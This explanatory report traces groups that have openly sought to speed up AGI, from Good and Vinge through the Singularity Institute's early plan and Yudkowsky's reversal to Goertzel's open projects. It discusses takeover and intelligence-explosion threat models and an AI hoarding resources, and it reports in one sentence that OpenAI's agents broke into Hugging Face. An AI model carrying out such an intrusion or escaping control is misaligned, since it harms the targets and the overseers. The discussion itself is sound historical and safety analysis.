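# Groups that openly try to speed up artificial general intelligence, and their reasons

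## What counts as openly trying to speed up AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Since 2000, a succession of institutes, online movements, companies and lobbying groups has argued that it should come sooner, while much of the public argument has been about how to make it safe or slow it down. Some of these groups believe that every year of delay causes deaths. Others fear that a rival will build it first, and a few think that minds greater than ours are the next step.

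Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system could meet this definition and still be poor at tasks nobody pays for.

### Superintelligence and the Singularity

Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than any person in nearly every intellectual field. The British statistician I. J. Good called it an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed everyone at all intellectual activities could design a better machine. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People now call this process, in which each version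 of an AI helps build a better one, recursive self-improvement.

The Singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence exists and change passes beyond human prediction or control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word this sense. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed attempt at the idea to a piece in the magazine Omni in January 1983. He set it out fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which named four routes: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that become superhumanly intelligent together with their users, links between person and machine close enough to make the pair superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of technology approaching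 "some essential singularity", but Vinge thought von Neumann still meant ordinary progress, rather than the superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered the essence of the Singularity.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularized the word "Singularity" with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, but he meant something gentler by it. In the first chapter, which The Kurzweil Library publishes online, he describes it as the culmination of a merger of human thought and human technology. He says growth will stay finite but become so steep that people who have not enhanced their brains will see a rupture in history. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, and repeated both dates in 2024. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he calls machines "a way of us expanding who we are".

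The ideas that share the name "Singularity" don't fit together well, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who had co-founded an institute to bring the Singularity about, pointed out in 2007. Kurzweil expects progress to follow smooth curves even after superhuman minds arrive. Good expected a sudden acceleration at that point, and Vinge held that nobody could foresee what came after it. The difference affects what "sooner" can mean, because someone who follows Good wants to reach a threshold early, while someone who follows Kurzweil wants the curve to steepen and may have no particular date to aim for.

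People have since used the word "Singularity" even more loosely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that the Singularity was already here, though he described one long exponential with no single tipping point. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, cites an expert who disagreed that this was proved by a recent break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own AI agents had carried out. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, thinks it "evident" that the early stages have begun, because AI now works at the frontier of human science, sometimes on its own. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports a similar view among Silicon Valley's leaders, who believe AI now drives change faster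 than people can keep up. These claims are mostly about the pace of change, whereas Vinge also required that a mind greater than any human one exist first.

Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. This is the weakest step in his argument. The process continues only if each improvement leads on average to at least one more, and it stalls if the gains shrink fast enough. If the first redesign adds ten points to a machine's ability score, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches twenty. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, note that technologies tend to improve quickly and then level off. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 50%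 thought it unlikely or quite unlikely, and the rest thought the chances were about even. The survey predates the language models on which the present argument rests, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think today.

### The first reasons for hurrying

Good's paper opens by arguing for speed: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He valued such a machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world. An earlier estimate had put Keynes's worth at no less than 100 billion pounds. Good also admitted that the machine's value might be negative and that the human race might become redundant. He required that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition that people who quote him often leave out.

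Good says little about why survival should depend on it. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, links the sentence to the Cold War and to Good's memory of machines that had helped defeat Germany. Barrat also found a 1998 biographical note in which Good now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

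Vinge made a different argument, that nobody can stop progress toward superhuman machines. Even if every government understood and feared the threat, progress would continue, because each step brings such a large economic, military and even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures someone else takes it first. Advocates of speed still use this argument, but Vinge was worried about the outcome. He thought human extinction was possible and did not believe anyone could keep a superhuman machine confined. He wrote that he might be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. His premise also doesn't imply that anyone should hurry. People may be able to delay for decades something they cannot prevent forever, so a group that wants to go faster also has to argue that it matters who gets there first, or that waiting does harm.

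Others expressed similar ideas before there was any organisation to join. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence by 2010 and that machines would later leave humans behind. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. Mark Potts belonged to the Extropians, a circle that hoped to overcome human limits through technology. In 1991 he coined the word Singularitarian for a person who believes in the concept of a Singularity, and it later came to mean a person who works to bring one about.

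### Who counts

A group openly tries to speed up AGI if its own documents state the goal of making AGI, the Singularity or AI progress in general happen sooner. Having "Singularity" in its name is not enough. For example, Singularity University, which Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced in 2009, set out to teach leaders to apply fast-improving technologies to large problems, which doesn't require wanting superintelligence sooner.

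This test considers only professed goals, so it misses people who hasten AGI while dreading it. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, reports that DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, found its first investor at a conference in Yudkowsky's circle, and that Altman once credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone to accelerate AGI. Yudkowsky is now the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, but a test based on effects would have to list him among the accelerators. That test would also require knowing how fast AI would have developed without him, which nobody knows, whereas readers can look up a stated goal.

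Some groups want the Singularity itself. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, began as one of these groups, and its founders wanted the Singularity to come sooner. Such a group would have failed if AI kept getting better at tasks like writing advertisements but never surpassed its makers.

Other groups want AI progress in general to go faster, and care less about where it leads. The clearest example is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible and without restriction. Anonymous accounts launched it on the social network X in 2022 as a parody of effective altruism (a movement that tries to measure how to do the most good), drawing on the ideas of the philosopher Nick Land. Its supporters believe that slowing progress in any way causes deaths that technology would have prevented.

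Groups that oppose limits on AI don't count as openly trying to speed up AGI unless they also call for it to arrive sooner. Xataka reports that one super PAC, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, has raised more than 75 million dollars to fight AI regulation. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. A donor can oppose regulation for reasons unrelated to AGI. A software firm may want to avoid the paperwork, and an economist may think a particular bill is clumsy. Someone convinced that AGI is a century away could sign the same petition as someone who wants it within months.

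People confuse the two positions partly because the same firm can hold both. Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote a *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that lists "existential risk", the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, as an enemy. The arguments also overlap, because a lobbyist with no interest in the Singularity can make two of the accelerationists' points: that those who warn of catastrophe are using fear to put up regulatory barriers that only large companies can afford, and that China will win if the United States slows down.

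Companies that build quickly while saying they would prefer a slower world are harder to classify. Former OpenAI employees who were convinced of the danger founded Anthropic, and Xataka summarises their reasoning as being that someone is going to build it, so it had better be them. Altman says he gets nervous at rumours that people believe they have solved alignment (making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend) well enough to go on training, yet his company trains some of the most capable models in the world. Such conduct may well speed up AGI, but the motive differs from an accelerationist's. If every competitor stopped tomorrow, "better us than them" would lose its force, while the accelerationist's argument that delay kills would still apply. Reluctant companies therefore matter here mainly as a comparison with firms that openly ask for speed.

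Government programmes are not the main subject either, although Xataka describes accelerationism as official national policy under President Trump. States want many things from AI, and some of those aims conflict with speeding it up. For example, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the company's models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That measure, much of which a judge has since blocked as retaliation, was not meant to speed up progress at Anthropic, one of the leading laboratories. This report covers governments mainly as the people these groups try to persuade.

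The main groups follow in order of founding. Two of them, OpenCog and SingularityNET, formed around the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Mechanize is a San Francisco start-up, the Alliance for the Future is a Washington lobbying group, and Leading the Future is the super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman support.

| Year | Group | Wants | Stated aim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | The Singularity | Bring the Singularity about sooner | A superintelligence would be benevolent (a belief it soon dropped) |
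| 2008 | OpenCog | The Singularity | Build AGI as open-source software | Open work makes AGI likelier to benefit everyone |
| 2009 | Andreessen Horowitz | Faster AI | Speed up technology, AI included (manifesto of 2023) | Slowing AI costs lives |
| 2017 | SingularityNET | The Singularity | Build AGI on a decentralised network | No single company should control it |
| 2022 | Effective accelerationism (e/acc) | Faster AI | Develop AI as fast as possible, without restriction | Every brake costs lives that technology would save |
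| 2024 | Alliance for the Future | No new limits | Oppose AI regulation | Fear of AI produces harmful laws |
| 2025 | Mechanize | Faster AI | Automate all work | Automation would bring great abundance |
| 2025 | Leading the Future | No new limits | Elect candidates who oppose strict AI rules | Heavy rules would hand the lead to China |

### Why it matters in late 2026

AI companies now report that AI does part of the work of building AI, which would be the first step in the loop that Good described. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) portrays Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate their own research. Anthropic reports that its models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026 (repeated in *Is This the Singularity?*). In early November, it acknowledged that its pace of progress could be twice that of 2024–2025, according to Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*.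 On 17 November, OpenAI rated its model Astra 6.2 "High" in AI self-improvement, according to The Random Archivist's *2027*. All of these figures and ratings are self-reported by companies with an interest in looking fast, and the two from November come here through bloggers. Anthropic's code figure also doesn't show how much of its research AI does, since much code is routine. Still, outside forecasters have moved their dates earlier since METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported from inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks some of them are overreacting, but he puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 not far under 50%. If he is anywhere near right, a group that speeds up or delays progress by even six months will have changed a large part of the time that remains.

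## Why did the Singularity Institute first want the Singularity sooner, and why did it change its mind?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence began in 2000 with a plan to build a superhuman AI within about ten years. It now has a different name and campaigns to halt such work. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, changed his mind because he stopped believing that a sufficiently intelligent mind would be good. His case for hurrying had depended on that belief more than he realized at the time.

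### The mailing lists

The Extropians formed around the philosopher Max More and *Extropy*, the magazine he co-founded in 1988. Their name came from "extropy", a word coined as the opposite of entropy. In the 1990s, they met mostly through an email list. Many of them distrusted governments that wanted to regulate new technology.

Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, going by the dates in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. From March 1999 he ran a mailing list for Singularitarians, and on 1 January 2000 he published two documents for them. *The Singularitarian Principles* described what a Singularitarian believes, above all that the Singularity is possible, good for the world and worth working for. The other document explained how to reach the Singularity. In *SITE*, the message announcing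 that second document to the Extropians, Yudkowsky (2000) gave a target date of 2010, assuming work began soon.

Yudkowsky (1999) had sketched an earlier timeline in *The next 100 months*. He imagined that in July 2007 a Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, would ask for a day's use of the planet's spare computing power. The people running this charitable scheme would all be Singularitarians. The institute would then announce that it was testing an AI, and nobody would mention the "Singularity".

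### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, began by defining failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, since no Singularity could follow it. He thought the most likely cause was nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule and might copy themselves. He expected powerful organisations to develop nanoweapons as fast as they could, keep them from everyone else, and use them at once for blackmail or attack. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that make war less likely, and that nanoweapons lack these limits. He admitted that he found the descent into war hard to picture in detail.

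He then estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010, or perhaps earlier, and expected AI in 2020 and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) in 2040. AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, but he judged it easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, so a determined effort might close the gap. He thought it was basically impossible to speed up uploading enough. The plan therefore called for an AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He offered these dates as deadlines rather than predictions, and acknowledged that he had not explained where most of his numbers came from.

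If those dates were right, Yudkowsky wrote, nobody could "afford to be picky" about the kind of Singularity they got. He argued that someone who preferred uploading would gain nothing by obstructing AI, because the quarrel would delay both and leave more time for a nanotechnological war.

Yudkowsky had in mind a "seed AI", less intelligent than a person at first but able to redesign itself. To interest newcomers, he recommended asking what happens to the doubling of computing speed every two years once AIs do the research. Suppose that AIs as capable as people double computing speed in two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and an endless series of doublings would fit into four years. This works only if the speed of thinking is all that limits research. Faster thinking doesn't speed up the construction of factories,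 and Yudkowsky noted that the cost of a chip factory also keeps doubling.

### Code, money and governments

Yudkowsky thought no single team could afford to write such a mind, so he wanted volunteers to build the core as open-source software, which anyone may read and change. He expected it to start as a programmers' tool that found bugs and made software cheaper to write. Companies would adopt it, and an industry would grow around it, as one had around the free operating system Linux. People with no interest in the Singularity would then improve the code that the seed AI needed. AI tools for programmers did become a large business about two decades later, but they came from neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, whereas Yudkowsky had expected people to design the architecture by hand.

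He put the cost of starting at around $100,000, with $300,000 available to support two programmers for three years. Later he hoped to rely on Silicon Valley millionaires. This part of the plan worked. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations over the winter of 2005–06, according to Timelines, and remained an important funder until 2015.

The plan also covered publicity. Yudkowsky wanted rich technologists and open-source programmers to hear the full case, and politicians and television to stay out of it for as long as possible, though he doubted that this could last. He also ruled out, as unethical, getting people attached to the promise of the Singularity and then using that attachment to persuade them there was no risk.

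Yudkowsky told his readers to oppose attempts to regulate AI and to "evade those regulations if they are successful". He said the project should keep copies of its work offshore and be ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If governments banned AI research altogether, he thought contributors could continue anonymously. He considered a complete and enforceable ban unlikely in the United States, and hoped that visible readiness to leave might persuade legislators that a ban would only send the industry abroad.

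He did worry about some side effects. He wanted to favour uses of AI that would help people adapt, such as education, over those that might cause mass unemployment. In case nanotechnology came first, he proposed survival stations in space and a seed AI designed in advance so it could run as soon as computers became much faster.

Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Institute on 27 July 2000. Five weeks later he still wanted the Singularity sooner, but he marked large parts of the plan obsolete because he now believed that a seed AI would need fewer resources than he had thought. He thought a private team could build it in three stages, without an open-source project and perhaps without an AI industry. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case that proved too hard.

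### What the Institute said it was for

The Institute's tax filings, which Timelines quotes, describe a more specific aim than accelerating AI, the reason people now often give for its founding.

| Years | Purpose given in the tax filings |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, stable, self-modifying AGI and foster a research community around AGI and Friendly AI |
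| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory and details of safe self-improving AI, and otherwise improve humanity's chance of surviving new technology |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build one "as necessary" |

"Friendly", with a capital F, was Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to be benevolent. None of the four statements mentions speed. The haste comes from the plan, which proposed creating an institute and gave it a deadline. So the common account is right about what Yudkowsky wanted in 2000. But the founders wanted one particular machine to exist before nanoweapons did, while "accelerate AI" suggests that they wanted the whole field to move faster for its own sake.

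The earliest statement may also make the founders look more cautious than they were in July 2000. It comes from a tax return, which an organisation completes after the year it covers, and by 2001 Yudkowsky was writing about little except Friendliness.

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) opens with a letter from its president that presents the Institute as a leader since 2000 in "studying the impact of advanced artificial intelligence". This description omits building such AI, which had been the first purpose in the Institute's filings until 2009.

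### Would a superintelligence be good?

Yudkowsky recounted his change of mind in a series of blog posts in 2008. In *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he describes growing up convinced that scientists and engineers had improved life for centuries while fearful people tried to stop them. His father used to say that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine, he read a book by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle that argued against predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He learned to suspect anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits.

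In 1997 or 1998 Yudkowsky heard fellow enthusiasts say that defending against nanotechnology would be easy. He disagreed, and while arguing with them he noticed for the first time that humanity might not survive. By his own admission, he kept his plan to build AI at full speed without rethinking it, "but now, with a different reason", which was to beat nanotechnology. He had wanted the Singularity since at least 1996, before he saw the danger it was supposed to rescue people from. That alone doesn't make his argument unsound, but it gave him less cause to look for the flaw in it.

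The flaw concerned what the AI would do once it existed. As a young man, Yudkowsky reasoned that if moral value exists, a superintelligence will probably discover it, and if it doesn't, a world in which AI kills everyone is no worse than the present one. He concluded that he should go ahead with building it in either case.

Both halves of this argument are weak. A mind could learn what is right and not care, much as a person can know the rules of chess without wanting to play. And people can want to go on living, and want their children to, whether or not objective values exist.

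Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, explains what finally changed his view. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which designs things without foresight. Then, for a science-fiction story, he invented a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without thought. These three examples led him to the general idea of an "optimization process", something that restricts the future to a narrow range of possibilities.

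The idea mattered because it stopped Yudkowsky from thinking of an AI as a person. He now pictured a machine that takes in information, predicts the results of possible actions, scores those results and does whatever scores highest. People easily imagine an AI wondering whether its goal is a good one, or realising that its programmers meant something else, but the scoring rule could be anything, and greater intelligence would only make the machine better at satisfying it. Yudkowsky concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. Computers and energy help with almost any goal, so a machine whose goal was never properly settled could go on collecting them indefinitely.

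The claim that intelligence and final goals are independent is now known as the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky later made it the first premise of his case for worrying about AI, which he sent as a list to the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan (2016) found much of the wording too full of jargon to judge, but agreed that AIs are "not automatically nice". Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways greater intelligence might lead to kinder behaviour. An AI might find cooperation useful, it might have a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They found each route insufficient, or unlikely without deliberate design. Cooperation is the least reassuring, since it lasts only as long as the AI needs people. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing for the Institute, concluded that if nobody can stop such a machine,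 a mere difference between its goals and ours could be disastrous.

Some philosophers still reject the thesis. Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* reports an argument by Müller and Cannon that even humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable and morally defensible. A superintelligence might be able to do this better. But the ability to examine a goal doesn't determine which standard a mind will use, or whether it will act on its conclusion. Even if Müller and Cannon are right that reflection can improve a mind's goals, Yudkowsky's old plan depended on the first machine reliably reaching good goals before it did anything irreversible.

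### When he changed his mind

Yudkowsky had begun to change his mind by 2001, although accounts of the Institute often date its shift to focusing on AI risk to 2005, when it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treats it as an open question whether a superhuman mind would benefit the world, and describes how to design one that would. A draft appeared in April 2001 and the finished version in June.

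At that stage, however, Yudkowsky regarded Friendliness as a precaution. He recalls thinking that designers should prefer a design they knew to be Friendly over one they were unsure of. He did not yet claim to know whether a superintelligence could devote itself to something as worthless as making paperclips.

The date of the final change is less clear. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, places it in late 2002. Yudkowsky and Ruby, in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index page for the posts, put it in 2003. Yudkowsky has also written that he is unsure of both the year and the order of events, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. One reader quoted a message he wrote on 9 December 2002, in which he still gave time pressure as one reason the Institute had chosen to work on AI. He wrote that he would have liked to see research on enhancing human intelligence,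 but nobody was paying for it and "Moore's Law goes on ticking", a reference to the steady growth of computing power. On his website, he calls everything he dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". The first step probably came by early 2001, and the full break in late 2002 or 2003.

### When does a race justify haste?

The argument for racing nanotechnology can be tested with some simple arithmetic. Let n be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity while people wait for a careful AI, c the chance that the careful AI then kills everyone, and h the chance that a hurried AI does. Suppose, generously, that hurrying removes the danger from nanotechnology altogether. Then hurrying gives humanity a better chance of survival only if

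h < 1 − (1 − n)(1 − c)

If n is 30% and a careful AI would be safe, the hurried AI must have less than a 30% chance of killing everyone. If the careful AI would still carry a 10% risk, the limit rises to 37%, because that risk adds to the danger of waiting.

Yudkowsky's plan looks reasonable given what he believed in 2000. He expected that without intervention the world would end in nanotechnological war, which puts n close to 100%, so even a very dangerous AI would be worth the gamble. He also treated h as close to zero, because he had never really believed that the Singularity could go wrong. By 2003 he thought his 1997 design would certainly have killed everyone. That puts h at 100%, so hurrying would not be worthwhile, however close the deadline.

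His estimate of 2010 for nanotechnology was also too early, and nobody has yet built the machines he feared. The error counts against him because he lacked good evidence for the date in 2000 and relied on expert guesses, adjusted for recent breakthroughs and investments. Readers of his 2008 posts found other weaknesses. Lara Foster thought an early nanotechnological accident would more likely kill several thousand people and lead to strict regulation than kill everyone. Tim Tyler pointed out that AI and nanotechnology would speed each other up. The plan required AI to catch up with nanoweapons, but a worldwide AI industry would also have helped the people designing those weapons.

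Yudkowsky rejected the same argument when it concerned rival AI projects. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he recalls once saying that anyone who paused to work on safety would lose to someone who didn't care about it. He came to see that even the best available project could kill everyone, and that the only safe rule he could have followed in his ignorance was to refuse to proceed until he knew it was safe. He wrote that this was hard to say in a field where researchers lost most of their standing by admitting "I'm not ready to write code."

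Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He expected making AI Friendly to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that solved safety first would probably not be the first to build AGI. He also thought people working on safety without a concrete design would miss important things. Another reader replied that there is no point in going faster unless you know your plan leads to a good outcome.

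That reply sets the standard of certainty too high, because a team with a small chance of causing disaster could still do good by overtaking a reckless one. But the first team would need some evidence that its own risk was lower, and in 2000 Yudkowsky had only his confidence that intelligence leads to goodness. Legg's point about needing a design to study is harder to dismiss, though it supports careful experiments more than it supports racing.

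### From building AI to halting it

The Institute still aimed to build AGI after Yudkowsky changed his mind. Its first change was to put safety work before code. In 2003 it cancelled the programming language from his plan, but its filings still listed creating a Friendly AI as its purpose, and in 2008 it gave a grant to OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. In December 2012 Singularity University acquired the Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and in January 2013 the Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That spring it announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

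By 2023 MIRI's leaders had concluded that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default, and they shifted their priorities back to public communication and to policy. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI now wants an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems much better and can secure them against misuse. The agreement would have to be international partly because, if one country bans the work, a determined project can move to another. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2000, when he still wanted the Singularity sooner.

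## What came of the attempts to build AGI as an open project?

In 2008 the Singularity Institute gave a grant to OpenCog, a project led by Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who still wants AGI sooner. He has spent two decades trying to build it in public, at first with open-source software and later with a cryptocurrency as well. None of his systems has reached AGI, and companies that used a different approach have overtaken them. His circle had more success in making AGI a recognised research goal. It also offered a new reason to hurry, that people can guide an early AGI more easily while computers are still slow.

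### From a workshop to OpenCog

In the early 2000s most AI researchers worked on narrow problems such as recognising speech, and many thought it disreputable to talk about human-level machines. Goertzel helped organise a workshop on AGI in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and an annual conference followed from 2008. Shane Legg, who had worked at one of Goertzel's earlier companies, suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to him as a book title, years before co-founding DeepMind. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel (2025) presented his current design at the 18th conference, held in Reykjavik.

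OpenCog started with code from Goertzel's company Novamente, and Novamente and the Institute first funded it. Goertzel became the Institute's director of research, although he says OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The relationship faded after the Institute changed leaders. According to *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012), the Institute preferred closed approaches to building AGI by 2012.

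OpenCog keeps its knowledge in the AtomSpace, a network of weighted links between concepts. Several methods work on this network together, including one for reasoning with uncertain facts and one for directing attention to what matters for the current goals. People can read parts of such a network directly, which is much harder with a neural network whose knowledge is spread over millions of numbers.

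The developers tested the design on robots and video game characters. A character might have goals such as keeping up its energy, reducing its uncertainty and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt intended human players to teach it right from wrong, but acknowledged that they had not yet chosen its social drives with friendliness in mind.

### The "Scary Idea"

In 2010 Goertzel described his work on his blog, and commenters told him they hoped it would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. He answered with an essay that the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, published on its site. He used "Scary Idea" to mean the view that advancing toward AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, but saw no good argument that it was likely to.

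He said he had never seen the argument clearly written down, so he reconstructed it from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
- Once an AI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast (a "hard takeoff"), and people could do little to stop it.
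- A hard takeoff from a design that nobody has proved friendly would probably produce a mind with no respect for people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the premise about random minds plausible, though he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He doubted that human values are fragile, because they have changed over time and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a system had clearly matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no estimate for the last premise and wanted to base one on experiments with early systems.

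He also doubted that anyone could prove a powerful AI safe. Such a proof would depend on current physics, which may change, and on an exact definition of safety, which nobody has. He suspected that any general intelligence able to run on affordable computers would be somewhat unpredictable.

His point about changing values is weaker than it looks, because the people whose values changed always had human bodies, families and fears. An AI that lacked one important human value would be a much larger departure. His objection to demanding proof is stronger, since a standard that no design can meet doesn't help anyone choose between designs.

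In January 2012, the Institute's executive director, Muehlhauser (2012), took up the disagreement directly in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. He began by saying both sides accepted that involuntary death is bad and the right technology could prevent it, that people can improve themselves by merging with technology, and that humanity is on a risky course. So they disagreed much more about how to reach a Singularity safely than about whether one would be welcome.

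On the disputed point, the Institute relied on arguments by Fox and Shulman, and later by Muehlhauser and Helm, against expecting a superintelligence to be kind. The Institute's defenders added that Goertzel's position was hard to make consistent. He seemed to agree that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. If so, they argued, the AI's goals have to be right before the explosion begins, and a builder who doesn't understand those goals precisely is unlikely to get them right.

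This reply works if the takeoff is fast. If improvement is gradual, developers have a chance to notice bad behaviour and correct it, as Goertzel expected. But his plan also depends on weak systems showing how strong ones will behave. A robot toddler may share its toys because it needs people's approval, so its sharing is little evidence of how a machine without that need would behave.

Goertzel still sees alignment as a matter of upbringing, and he compared it to good parenting in a recent debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, according to Shapira in *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*. His own work with Pitt contains an objection to this. They trace human empathy to parents' touch in infancy and other features of the body, which an AI in a video game lacks. They therefore proposed giving AGI explicit, stable goals instead of copying human motivation. Such goals might help, but the designers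 would have to choose the right ones, which is what worried the Institute.

Goertzel had listed the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the experts who rejected the Scary Idea, but that support also proved unreliable. Goertzel's paper *Superintelligence* (2015) responds to a book in which, by Goertzel's summary, Bostrom treats advanced AI as potentially a major existential risk and wants heavy regulation.

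### Why build AGI early and in the open?

Goertzel and Pitt proposed nine ways to improve the odds of a friendly AGI, though they did not claim that anyone could guarantee one. The ninth was "Develop advanced AGI sooner not later." They noted the irony of recommending an early start as a way to keep development slow. They argued that the same ideas take longer to turn into working systems today than they will in ten years, because hardware, programming languages and algorithms keep improving. Developers who start early would therefore have more time at each stage to study what they have built and revise both the design and the ethical theory.

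If computing speed doubles every two years, an experiment that takes 32 days now will take one day ten years from now. A team that starts then could run a month of today's experiments in a day, but would have far less time to think between them. This is an early form of the overhang argument, which holds that unused computing power builds up and then causes a sudden jump in AI capability.

Goertzel and Pitt wanted to finish the slow, careful stage before people who cared little about ethics could "rush ahead with brute force approaches". This plan works only if early systems are general enough for researchers to learn something about AGI from them. If AGI needs far more computing power than was available in 2012, researchers who start early will mostly learn about video-game characters. Early work also trains people and spreads ideas that bring the dangerous stage closer. The argument therefore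 holds only if understanding of ethics grows faster than the power of the machines, and Goertzel and Pitt offered no estimate of either. They correctly predicted that more impressive AI would attract more money to AI ethics.

Their case for openness was more tentative, and they called it an intuition. They distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone. Outsiders can find bugs in published code and flaws in published designs. Secrecy isn't reliable protection, because a member of a closed group can defect or an outside power can seize the group's work.

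They recognised that terrorists could copy an open project and turn it into something dangerous. They replied that terrorist groups make little use of the public knowledge already available about many dangerous technologies, because their members seldom have the skill to build advanced systems. This reply fails for AGI, since a sufficiently capable AI could supply the missing skill. It is also hard to reconcile with Goertzel's remark on the IEET site that he worried more about "nasty humans" using early AGI for destruction than about a hard takeoff.

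Openness also makes it harder to keep a measured pace. A team that has published its code can pause to study a problem, but it can't make anyone else wait. Goertzel and Pitt imagined this happening to their own project. In their scenario, a team building an "AGI Nanny", a machine that would hold back more advanced AGI until people understood it better, competes with a hastier team using a copy of the same software.

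They thought a government ban was very unlikely because other countries would carry on and no test could reliably separate narrow AI from early AGI. A workshop of about a dozen experts had tried to devise such tests without reaching a definite conclusion. They also thought monitoring would be close to impossible, which is less convincing now. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel now writes of companies committing on the scale of a hundred billion dollars to computing, and spending that large is much easier to detect than a few programmers.

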